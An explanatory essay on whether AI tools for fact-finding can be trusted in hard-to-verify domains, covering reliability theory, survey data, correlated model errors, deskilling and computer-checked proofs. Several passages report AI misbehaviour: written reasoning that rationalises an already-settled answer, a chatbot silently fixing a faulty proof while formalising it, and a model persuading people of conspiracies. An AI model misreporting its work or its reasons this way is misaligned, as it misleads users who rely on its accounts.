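# Trusting AI tools for finding out what is true: hard-to-verify questions and the lasting effects of early design

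## What AI epistemic tools are, and what tracking the truth means

An AI epistemic tool is an AI system that people use to find out, check, forecast or explain what is true. The most familiar kind is the general chatbot. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot three questions: whether ibuprofen is safe with her blood-pressure tablets, whether a rent cap would leave her city's tenants better off in ten years, and whether crabs are conscious. The chatbot answers each in a few clear paragraphs, in the same confident tone. She can check the ibuprofen answer with a pharmacist or against the leaflet in the box. She would have to wait ten years to check the rent answer, and economists would then disagree about how much of the change the cap caused. There is no agreed test for whether crabs are conscious.

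The ibuprofen question has an accessible ground truth, an independent standard of the right answer against which someone can score the tool's output. A domain is hard to verify when ground truth is late, expensive to obtain, disputed or missing. Lukas Finnveden raised the problem of relying on AI in such domains in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. He argued that AI will in time do much of society's fact-finding and that people may trust its findings too much or too little. He and Owen Cotton-Barratt extended this argument in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026). They expect that, as AI systems take over the development work, the difficulty will shift from building strong tools to getting people to trust the right ones and making the tools track the truth where that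 is hard to verify.

### The tools and how they produce an answer

Besides chatbots, AI epistemic tools include answer engines, which search the web and write a reply instead of listing links, and research agents, which run many searches on their own and compile a report. Automated fact-checkers compare a claim with evidence, and forecasting systems put probabilities on future events. Other tools exist mainly as proposals. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes software that would add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems further in the future that would pursue knowledge without sustained human input and change what others come to know, acting as scientists, historians, journalists or archivists.

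Most of these tools run on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, correcting the parameters after each error. Through this process, the parameters come to store a great deal of information about the world. Further training, partly on human ratings of answers, trains it to respond to questions. When the woman types her question, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. With web search, the model first writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds passages from them to the model's input, so the answer depends on those passages as well as on the parameters. A research agent repeats this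 process many times, comparing sources and backtracking when they conflict. For most questions, though, any checking is against other text rather than the world itself, and how a model weighs conflicting sources remains largely opaque, as Marchal and colleagues note.

An AI system can be an epistemic tool even if it doesn't work. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado makes this point in *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, which classifies AI by its purpose. Developers build AI for inquiry, to work on data through operations such as prediction and analysis, whereas a bulldozer extends what bodies can do. A false model is still a device for acquiring knowledge, though a bad one, just as a broken corkscrew is still a corkscrew. In a preprint of the article, Alvarado (2022) called these technologies "exclusively and intrinsically" designed to enhance people as knowers. The published version claims only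 that AI is primarily for epistemic uses, which is easier to defend because many people also use chatbots for other purposes, such as writing birthday verses.

### Being right and tracking the truth

Bertrand Russell used the example of a stopped clock to show that a true belief can fall short of knowledge. A man looks at the clock at exactly three o'clock, not knowing that it has stopped at three, and forms a true belief about the time. Two later accounts explain what he is missing.

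In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argued that a person who truly believes something by a certain method knows it only if she would not have believed it by that method had it been false, and would still have believed it in slightly different circumstances where it was true. He called this tracking. The man with the clock fails the test because the clock would have shown three even if it had been ten to three. An AI tool tracks the truth in this sense if it gives an answer because the answer is true, and would not have given it had it been false.

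Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs in the long run. A stopped clock, read to the nearest minute, is right for only two of the 1,440 minutes in a day, so a belief based on it isn't justified even when it happens to be true. Marchal and colleagues adopt this view, known as reliabilism, because it suits machines. An AI system doesn't need to understand the truth or intend anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

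The two accounts usually agree, but an invented example shows how far they can part. Imagine that 95% of the drug combinations people ask about are safe. A tool that answers "safe" to every query is right 95% of the time, which sounds reliable, and it fails Nozick's condition completely, because it would have answered "safe" for a lethal combination too. Now take a tool that answers "safe" for 98% of the safe combinations and for 10% of the dangerous ones. Its overall accuracy is 97.6%, hardly better on paper. To see the difference, compare how much each answer should change a user's mind:

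odds of safety after the answer = odds before × P("safe" if it is safe) / P("safe" if it is dangerous)

For the tool that always gives the same answer, the fraction is 1, so the user's odds stay at 19 to 1. For the other tool, the fraction is 9.8, which raises the odds to about 186 to 1. That tool also catches nine in ten dangerous combinations, while the first catches none. So when one answer is right most of the time, a tool can score well on accuracy without tracking the truth at all.

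A clock that is always five minutes fast has the opposite fault. It never shows the right time, but its reading changes with the time, so anyone who knows the error can subtract it. Many useful instruments have this kind of error. But nobody knows whether a chatbot's answer about crabs is like the fast clock or the stopped one.

Both accounts are difficult to apply to AI. Nozick's condition is of little use for claims that could not have been false, such as "17 is prime" and, according to many philosophers, basic moral principles. We can still ask whether the tool's method goes wrong on similar questions, such as whether 21 is prime, but this brings us back to Goldman's account, which requires us to specify the process being assessed. "A chatbot answering a question", "this model answering with web search" and "this model summarising drug leaflets" all describe what happened when the woman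 asked about ibuprofen, and each may have a different success rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among such descriptions the generality problem. It matters in practice for AI tools because a developer who advertises a single accuracy figure has already chosen which questions to average over.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A good informant has several virtues that people confuse, and a tool can have one without the others. A truthful informant avoids stating falsehoods. An honest one states only what it believes is true and admits what it doesn't know. A Victorian doctor who believed that bad air spreads cholera, and told a patient so, was honest but wrong. A salesman who praises a tonic he thinks is useless may, by luck, be telling the truth.

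Honesty is hard to apply to a language model because it seems to require beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether models have any. Marchal and colleagues avoid this problem by judging behaviour. On their view, a system does the same job if it reliably acts as an honest informant would, whatever goes on inside it. A model can still fall short of this. They note, for example, that the reasoning a model writes out can be a plausible explanation for an answer it had in effect already settled on. Such an answer may be true, but the stated reasons are a poor guide to whether it is.

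Reliability here means how often a tool is right, and calibration means how well its stated confidence matches that frequency. A tool is calibrated if, at every confidence level, the share of its claims that are right equals that level. For example, four in five of the claims it makes with 80% confidence should be right. A tool that gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right nine times in ten is reliable but badly calibrated, because it is underconfident. A tool can also be calibrated without tracking the truth. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A good calibration score, like a good accuracy score, therefore doesn't show that a tool's answers depend on the facts.

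Measuring either quality requires ground truth and enough scored answers to form a track record. Forethought attributes part of the success of AI coding agents to the availability of ground truth, since a program either works or does not. If a chatbot gives a 70% probability that crabs are conscious, there is no known answer to check that figure against. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's list of open theoretical problems includes what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated in a domain without clear ground truth.

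### Whether a machine can be trusted

People often speak of trusting objects. Viehoff (2023) gives the example of trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route. *Keep Trusting* uses a bathroom scale, and adds that such loose usage makes it hard to test intuitions about AI. Philosophers mostly follow Annette Baier, who in 1986 distinguished trust from reliance by how people react when things go wrong. Someone who merely relied feels disappointed, while trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In her example, Kant's neighbours told the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed in him without having any complaint against him. On this view, trust is appropriate only towards those who can answer for what they do, so a chatbot is something to rely on rather than trust.

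Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that science needs trust in Baier's demanding sense, because a modern research team divides its work so finely that no member can vouch for the whole result. Each member depends on colleagues whose work she lacks the expertise to check. She needs them to be honest, since they could fake data, and to judge well which risks of error are worth taking. Peer review and record-keeping reduce the risk of being misled, but someone still has to trust the reviewers and record-keepers. Instruments used to fit this account because scientists could trust the people who understood them and took responsibility for them, much as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.

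Koskinen thinks many AI systems break that link. She takes from Paul Humphreys the notion of essential epistemic opacity: a process is essentially opaque to a person if the kind of being she is makes it impossible for her to know everything about the process that bears on the result. If a system is opaque in this way even to its developers, nobody who fully understands it can vouch for it, and scientists rely on it blindly. In Koskinen's example, researchers designed a printed patch to fool image classifiers, which then labelled almost any scene containing it a toaster. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster but could miss a more plausible error.

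Juan Durán and Nico Formanek use Goldman's reliabilism to defend relying on opaque computation. They argue that scientists may rely on it if they have tested its results, varied the conditions, looked at its past successes and failures and drawn on expert knowledge. Koskinen grants that this describes practice well but objects that it leaves out responsibility. *Living with Uncertainty*, a direct response to her, argues that developers can be held responsible for systems they do not fully understand, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in science done entirely by humans. Koskinen sees no problem when an opaque system only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then justify by other means. Her worry applies when the system's output is itself the justification, which will often be the case in a hard-to-verify domain.

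Alvarado is more open to using the word "trust". In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (2022) he argues that the only kind AI could deserve is epistemic trust, which people give to a source purely for its capacity to provide information. He rejects trust between friends and a patient's trust in a doctor's care as models. In *AI as an Epistemic Technology* he also rejects the comparison with medicines, which defenders of opaque AI often make by pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works. He argues that the need for an explanation depends largely on who is asking. A patient may take a pill without one, but a doctor who consults a radiologist wants reasons, and AI plays the radiologist's role. He leaves open whether AI merits epistemic trust.

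The two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Koskinen's argument is strong for institutions, which need someone to hold to account when a result turns out false. It is less helpful to the woman with three questions, who mainly wants to know how often answers of each kind are right, and both philosophers would tell her to look for evidence of reliability. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) proposes that, without settling the disagreement, we can reason about an AI system as if it were a human witness and ask it the questions we would ask a human expert, while remembering that this comparison is only a model. *Caveat usor* (2023) rejects the sceptics' view of trust in AI but still warns against trusting any system blindly, however well designed it is.

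Trust in the thin sense is a willingness to act on a tool's answers without checking each one. Whether it is appropriate depends on whether the tool is reliable enough for the purpose. A tool that is right nine times in ten is reliable enough for settling a bet about the height of a mountain, but not for deciding which medicines to take together.

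## How much people already rely on AI for facts, and what is lost if it becomes the main route

The longest-running international figures on how many people ask AI for facts come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford. For its *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), YouGov polled about 2,000 people online in each of nine countries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026), by the report's co-author Simon, puts the share who had used generative AI to get information in the past week at 38%, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. The three figures are comparable. According to *Argentina lidera el uso semanal de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), from the Argentine news channel C5N, the 38% is the average for the six countries the institute has polled since 2024: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US.

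The poll relies on respondents' memories of what they did, and its online panel misses people who are rarely online, so the true share of all adults is probably lower. According to the report, differences of two points or less mean little, but a rise of 14 points in a year is far larger than that.

When the survey asked what people had done that week under the broad heading of "getting information", 24% had researched a topic, 20% had asked for advice and 18% had asked a chatbot a factual question. The last figure was 11% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), and 6% the year before that. Many more people see AI answers without looking for them. Simon reports that 57% of respondents in the nine countries had seen an AI-generated answer or summary in a search engine that week.

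People turn to AI much less for news. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), a Portuguese press report on the same survey, puts weekly use at 8% across the nine countries and 12% in the US, where it is now close to CNN's online reach. In Britain, *News Report 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,397 adults by the communications regulator Ofcom, found that 21% had used AI tools for news. Ofcom asked about the past month rather than the past week and encouraged respondents to count news they had merely come across, which helps to explain its higher figure. Press Gazette (2026) reports that use in Ofcom's survey was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 37%. Fewer still use AI for information about elections. In Pew Research Center's newsletter *The Briefing*, 8% of Americans said they were using chatbots for information about the year's elections, mostly to look up candidates or check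 facts.

### What people mean when they say they trust it

Most people who use AI for information say they trust what they get. Simon puts the share at 75% among those who ask factual questions, 76% among those who ask for advice and 72% among those who use it for news. But these people chose to use a chatbot, and anyone who distrusted chatbots had a reason not to. The institute's 2025 survey also asked about AI answers in search results, which appear whether or not the searcher wants them, and found that 50% trusted them. The Digital News Report, the institute's larger survey of 45 markets, shows the same gap between users and the wider public. According to The Decoder, 20% of all its respondents trust chatbots for news, compared with 44% of those who use them for it.

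People are even more wary of AI as an author. Only 12% of respondents in the nine countries feel comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 67% for news made entirely by a journalist, according to ECO. In Britain, 56% of adults would trust a news story less if AI had written it, according to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026). Someone who distrusts AI-written news can still ask a chatbot to explain the day's headlines, perhaps because they see it as passing on what journalists found.

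People seem to use AI more for convenience than because they trust it. Simon found that 64% chose speed and ease as a reason, 56% liked being able to converse, and 21% said AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. A tool that people adopt for convenience can spread without anyone having judged it accurate. The surveys can't show whether people's trust in AI is deserved, because that takes experiments that compare trust with the tool's error rate.

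### The argument that errors would go uncorrected

Many writers worry about a world in which AI is the main route to facts. Their worry can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Most people will get most of their facts through a few AI systems.
2. These systems share errors, so that where one is wrong the others tend to be wrong in the same way.
3. Other sources of facts, and the skills people need to use them, will wither.

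If all three premises hold, an error in the leading systems would reach most people, a second system would probably repeat it, and few people would have the means to notice, so it would go uncorrected. All three are necessary. If newspapers, reference works and expert judgement remain strong, for instance, someone can still catch the mistake without relying on AI, however many people have heard it.

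A more accurate source can be worse to depend on in the long run if its errors last longer. As an invented example, suppose that newspapers get ten claims in a hundred wrong, and that rivals and readers correct half of the remaining errors each year. Suppose an AI system gets only four in a hundred wrong, but nobody ever corrects them. After one year, five newspaper errors remain against the AI system's four, so the public is slightly better off with AI. After two years, only two or three newspaper errors remain, while the AI system still has four.

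### Will a few systems become the main route?

The number of AI systems people use is already small. ECO reports weekly use of 34% for ChatGPT, 24% for Google's Gemini, 11% for Microsoft Copilot and 7% for Claude. Copilot and ChatGPT also overlap, because Microsoft built Copilot largely on models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Most of the AI answers people see in search results come from Google.

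It is less clear whether most people will get most of their facts from AI. The share of respondents who use it for information each week has grown by 13 or 14 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would pass half in 2027. But the surveys don't measure what share of a person's facts come from AI. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week and learns everything else from television, colleagues and the radio counts as a weekly user.

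Surveys suggest that people have so far added AI to their other news sources more than they have replaced those sources with it. Ofcom found that only 5% of British adults get their news solely through online intermediaries, a category that includes social media and search engines as well as AI, and that the average adult comes across about 12 news sources a month. The Decoder reports that only 1% of people across 45 markets call chatbots their main source of news. The heaviest news consumers are also the most likely to use chatbots for news, at 18% of self-described news lovers compared with 7% of casual consumers. Weekly chatbot use for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Digital News Report, but Press Gazette (2026) notes that it did not rise in the UK or the US.

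The clearest sign that AI is replacing other sources is in how people look things up. ECO reports that, among people who use generative AI, the share who now use search engines less is 13 percentage points larger than the share who use them more. For news sites, the difference is 3 points. This evidence makes it plausible that AI is replacing other sources for everyday factual questions, such as one about ibuprofen that someone would once have typed into Google. For news and public affairs, that remains a forecast.

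### Do the systems share errors?

The value of a second opinion depends on where it comes from. Take a yes-or-no question and five sources, each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are right:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If five independent sources are each right 80% of the time, the majority of them is right 94% of the time. If the five are copies of one source, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so consulting the other four adds no accuracy.

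Unanimity can mislead even more. When five independent sources all answer "yes", the odds in favour of "yes" rise by a factor of 4 to the fifth power, or 1,024, but when five copies agree, the odds rise only by a factor of 4, as they would with a single source. A user who doesn't know which kind she has consulted will badly overrate the agreement of copies. Because copies never dissent, she also loses a warning that the answer may be wrong. With independent sources, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, and in more than 99% of those cases at least one source dissents, which gives her a reason to look further.

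Real AI systems fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have matched a third of the time. The 60% rate is what would result if the models copied each other in two-fifths of these cases and picked at random in the rest. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures.

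That last finding is the most troubling, because people will use the best models, but part of it may come from the test questions. Some have wrong answer keys. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) checked a widely used test and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained an error. When several models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, they are all marked wrong and appear to share a mistake. Wrong keys account for a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models. Some questions also have one tempting wrong option that would fool people answering independently too.

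Even so, there are good reasons to expect overlap among chatbots. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, which includes a growing amount of AI output, and systems that search the web often retrieve the same pages. If the top results for a question contain the same mistake about a drug, three different chatbots can repeat it.

Human sources share errors too. Hundreds of newspapers print the same agency report, and generations of textbooks have copied one another's mistakes. The argument works only if AI systems share errors more than the sources they replace, and Kim and colleagues did not make that comparison. Their work does suggest that asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems, and that asking one from another company only partly fixes this.

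### Are other sources withering?

People who read an AI answer often stop there. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. When a Google results page carried an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session on the results page in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without one. Pew did not assign the summaries at random, and Google tends to show them for longer queries phrased as questions, which a short reply may settle anyway. Their effect on clicks could therefore be larger or smaller than the difference between 8% and 15%. Whatever that effect is, people rarely opened the sources a summary cited, clicking on a link inside it in only 1% of visits.

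People seem to check sources less than they think. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of six countries, a third of those who saw AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources. Pew's records cover only the United States, but if anything like a third of Americans did this, Pew would have recorded far more than one click in a hundred visits. Even fewer people may click through from chatbots. According to The Decoder, 4% of people say they often click through from a chatbot's answer about the news, compared with 19% from a search engine.

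Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, and news executives expect a further 43% fall over three years, according to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*. The worldwide figure comes from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for more than 2,500 news sites. Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) gives a fall of 38% for the US. The institute doesn't attribute the decline to AI alone. Readers had been moving to social media and video for years, and Google changes how it ranks and displays news for its own reasons.

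Losing visitors can eventually close a source by cutting its income or, if volunteers run it, their motivation. The Reuters Institute's *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”*, an opinion essay, predicts that AI will "starve many institutions" whose reporting supplies the facts it repeats. The best evidence for this so far comes from outside journalism. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (2024), by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, compares Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public, with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was hard to get, and with mathematics forums, where early versions were of little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these other sites.

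The comparison groups make this stronger evidence than a simple trend. Anyone who read an answer on the site could correct it, whereas only one person sees an answer in a private chat. But programming is an unusual case, because chatbots were good at it early and programmers can test the advice by running the code. A chatbot can't replace a local newspaper in the same way, because it can't attend a council meeting. People also still seem to want reporters. ECO reports that, in the six countries with past data, comfort with news made entirely by journalists rose from 58% in 2024 to 64% in 2026.

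### Are the skills withering too?

A person who has lost the habit of finding things out is less able to notice an error, even if good sources still exist. The most discussed evidence of such a loss is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared only examinations done without the system, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

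The doctors may have come to rely on the AI and looked less carefully without it, but the study can't establish this because it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI. The patients in the second period may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed, and the doctors' workload had risen. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A change in attention would fit that timescale better, and doctors could probably reverse it more easily.

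In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues report a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some classes had an ordinary chatbot, some had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and others had only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the exam that followed, which everyone sat without AI. Students with the hint-giving version did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI, so the harm depended on the tool's design.

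Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun studied something closer to everyday fact-finding in experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025. They asked people to learn about a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or web links, and then to write advice for a friend. People who had read the summary wrote shorter and less original advice, even when the researchers gave both groups the same core facts. Readers who didn't know which group had written the advice were also less likely to adopt the summary group's advice. The experiments are evidence of shallower learning on one occasion, but they don't show that people lose the ability to search and compare sources, as the third premise claims. Testing that would require following people for years.

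### Everyone already depends on others

One objection to this whole argument is that people have never checked most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that believing without checking is often rational. His best-known example is a physics paper on the lifetime of certain subatomic particles. It had 99 authors, who had to rely on one another in the way Koskinen describes. Hardwig concluded that a layperson can have good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe it. If she insists on thinking it through alone, she will often do worse. The woman who asks about her tablets would not have run a clinical trial herself, and her pharmacist hasn't run one either.

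Hardwig's point shows that depending on others is not in itself a loss. The argument about correction still holds, because his physicists depended on many people who could catch each other's mistakes. Rival laboratories repeated measurements, and a physicist could build a career on finding a colleague's error. Someone who switches from a pharmacist, a leaflet and a newspaper to a single chatbot is no more dependent than before, but she has fewer chances to come across a source that disagrees.

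Some people use chatbots as an additional check on other sources. ECO reports that 28% of people who use AI for news had asked it to evaluate a source, and the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts the figure at 33% across 45 markets. Some Americans also ask chatbots to check claims about the elections. Someone who sees a doctored quotation on social media might not check it at all without a chatbot.

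There is also good evidence that AI can correct false beliefs that other sources have failed to shift. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence with one group over three rounds of conversation, and discussed an unrelated topic with a control group. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the first group, and the effect lasted at least two months. The team had a professional fact-checker rate 128 of the model's claims, and he judged one misleading and none false.

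Later experiments suggest that the model persuades people through facts. In a follow-up, *Just the Facts*, the same team varied the model's instructions and found that the effect disappeared when the model had to persuade without facts or evidence. In a 2025 experiment with 955 people, Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations reduced belief about as much as when participants knew they were talking to AI. This is evidence against the worry that people simply defer to machines.

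However, the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In a 2026 preprint, *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with the model GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue against the theory in some conversations and for it in others. A version without its safety restrictions raised belief as much as it lowered it, and the standard version produced similar results. Participants rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people, and a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief.

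These experiments therefore support the optimistic case only where the model argues from true claims. Costello's team could establish this for conspiracy theories because a fact-checker could look up the model's claims about the moon landings or the 11 September attacks. If the same model spent three rounds persuading the woman that crabs are conscious, or that a rent cap would help her city's tenants, a fact-checker could confirm many of the facts it cited and still not know whether it had moved her towards the truth.

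## What makes an answer hard to verify, and how far a good record elsewhere carries over

Five separate difficulties can make an answer hard to verify, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, the woman could learn something about her rent cap by waiting ten years, but she would learn nothing about crabs that way.

Some answers are hard to verify because they come late. The question of how many people will live in Nigeria in 2056 has a definite answer, but nobody can check a forecast against a census for thirty years. Forethought mentions very long-run forecasts as a case where the ground truth is well defined but unavailable.

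An answer can be hard to verify because checking it takes too much expert time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The proof is 1,147 pages long. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct. Each step is either valid or invalid, but very few people can tell which, and they have limited time to check.

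People may dispute the standard for political reasons. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian (2019) found that an expansion of rent control in San Francisco helped sitting tenants stay in their homes but led landlords to cut the supply of rental housing in the affected buildings by 15%, which probably raised rents for everyone else. Two economists can accept these findings and still disagree about whether the city's tenants were better off, because one cares most about people already housed and the other about those still looking.

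An answer can be hard to verify because there is no agreed standard for judging it, as in philosophy and in conceptual research, where people try to find better ways of thinking about a problem. Forethought asks what makes a conceptual clarification actually clarifying rather than just satisfying, but offers no test.

Finally, someone may gain from a wrong answer. Tobacco companies paid for decades of research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. The question had an ordinary scientific answer, but the money made it harder for outsiders to see. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* gives a smaller example from AI: OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a supposedly independent mathematics test, and the funding became public only after an OpenAI model had set a record on it.

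The rent question has at least three of these problems at once: its answer comes late, people dispute the standard, and landlords and tenants both have money at stake. Finnveden's 2024 essay for Forethought suggests that such combinations are typical. He contrasts building technology with understanding the world, in which he includes forecasting, policy and philosophy. He says builders usually get quicker feedback from experiments, have more precise mathematical models, can work on one part at a time and have fewer political biases to correct for. He grants exceptions to all four. If he is broadly right, AI will improve fastest at the work people need the least help judging.

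### Philosophy and the missing method

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, has made the best-known argument that the lack of a standard in philosophy is dangerous. His argument concerns metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and what makes philosophical reasoning good. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) and related posts, he starts by contrasting philosophy with mathematics. Mathematicians can check a machine's proofs without trusting the machine because they can say what a correct proof is, but philosophers have no comparable standard for a correct argument. Philosophers can make some progress, but nobody understands their method well enough to write it down as a procedure or turn it into a score.

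Developers who want an AI system to be good at philosophy therefore have to train it on human examples or human approval. Training on examples may copy human mistakes, and training on approval may teach the system to be convincing rather than correct. Advanced AI also raises the stakes by bringing philosophical questions with practical consequences. If people misjudge the moral status of digital minds, to use Forethought's example, they could hand the future to machines that feel nothing or mistreat machines that feel a great deal. Dai concludes that it would be much safer to understand philosophical reasoning before delegating such questions to AI. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with Dai, discusses whether the philosophical competence of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

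Humans got this far without a theory of philosophy, so an AI system that learned from their writing might do as well. But human philosophy moves slowly. Critics have had centuries to find the flaws in Descartes's arguments, and they would not have that time if a system produced a thousand plausible treatises a day. There may also be no correct method, and people's philosophical habits may be products of their history, much like their tastes. In that case, research could not find a correct method for an AI system to follow, and people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse, a decision that is also hard to delegate.

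Dai's argument is strongest when applied to premises. Logic can settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and experiments can settle some of the premises. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported in 2009 that hermit crabs given small electric shocks were more likely to abandon a less preferred kind of shell. A chatbot can report this finding accurately, and the woman can look it up. But neither logic nor the experiment establishes the premise that matters, which is that an animal that weighs a shock against a good shell must be feeling something.

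### Proofs that a computer has checked

Answers in mathematics can be easier to verify, because a computer can do checking that would take people a lot of work. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions by its model Astra to ten problems that had been open for ten years or more. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no instance of "sorry", the word that marks a step without a proof.

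Two months later OpenAI released far more work with far less checking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A day after the release OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen more.

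The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only the errors that someone has found. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can work out how often the model fails.

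The checked results may be a poor guide to the unchecked ones, because OpenAI did not pick the 42% at random, and the results that are easiest to put into Lean may also be the least likely to contain an unnoticed mistake. A random sample would be much more informative. If mathematicians picked 50 of the unchecked results at random, examined them fully and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the rest were wrong. This works because a proof can be checked, even if that takes a lot of work, whereas nobody could check 50 answers about consciousness in the same way.

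Lean also settles less than it seems to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that when Lean accepts a proof, the formal theorem is true, but the written argument beside it may still be wrong. They asked a chatbot to put a faulty proof into Lean. The proof claimed that

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

which fails at x = 0, where the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot quietly used the correct one and returned a valid Lean proof, so a user who saw only that Lean had accepted it would have believed that her own argument was sound.

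Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper needs four more derivatives of the input than of the output to control a certain function. The nearest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker result, and its proof takes a different route. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen told reporters that he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on Lean if a person has checked that the formal statement means the same as the English one. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written paper has to check that step herself.

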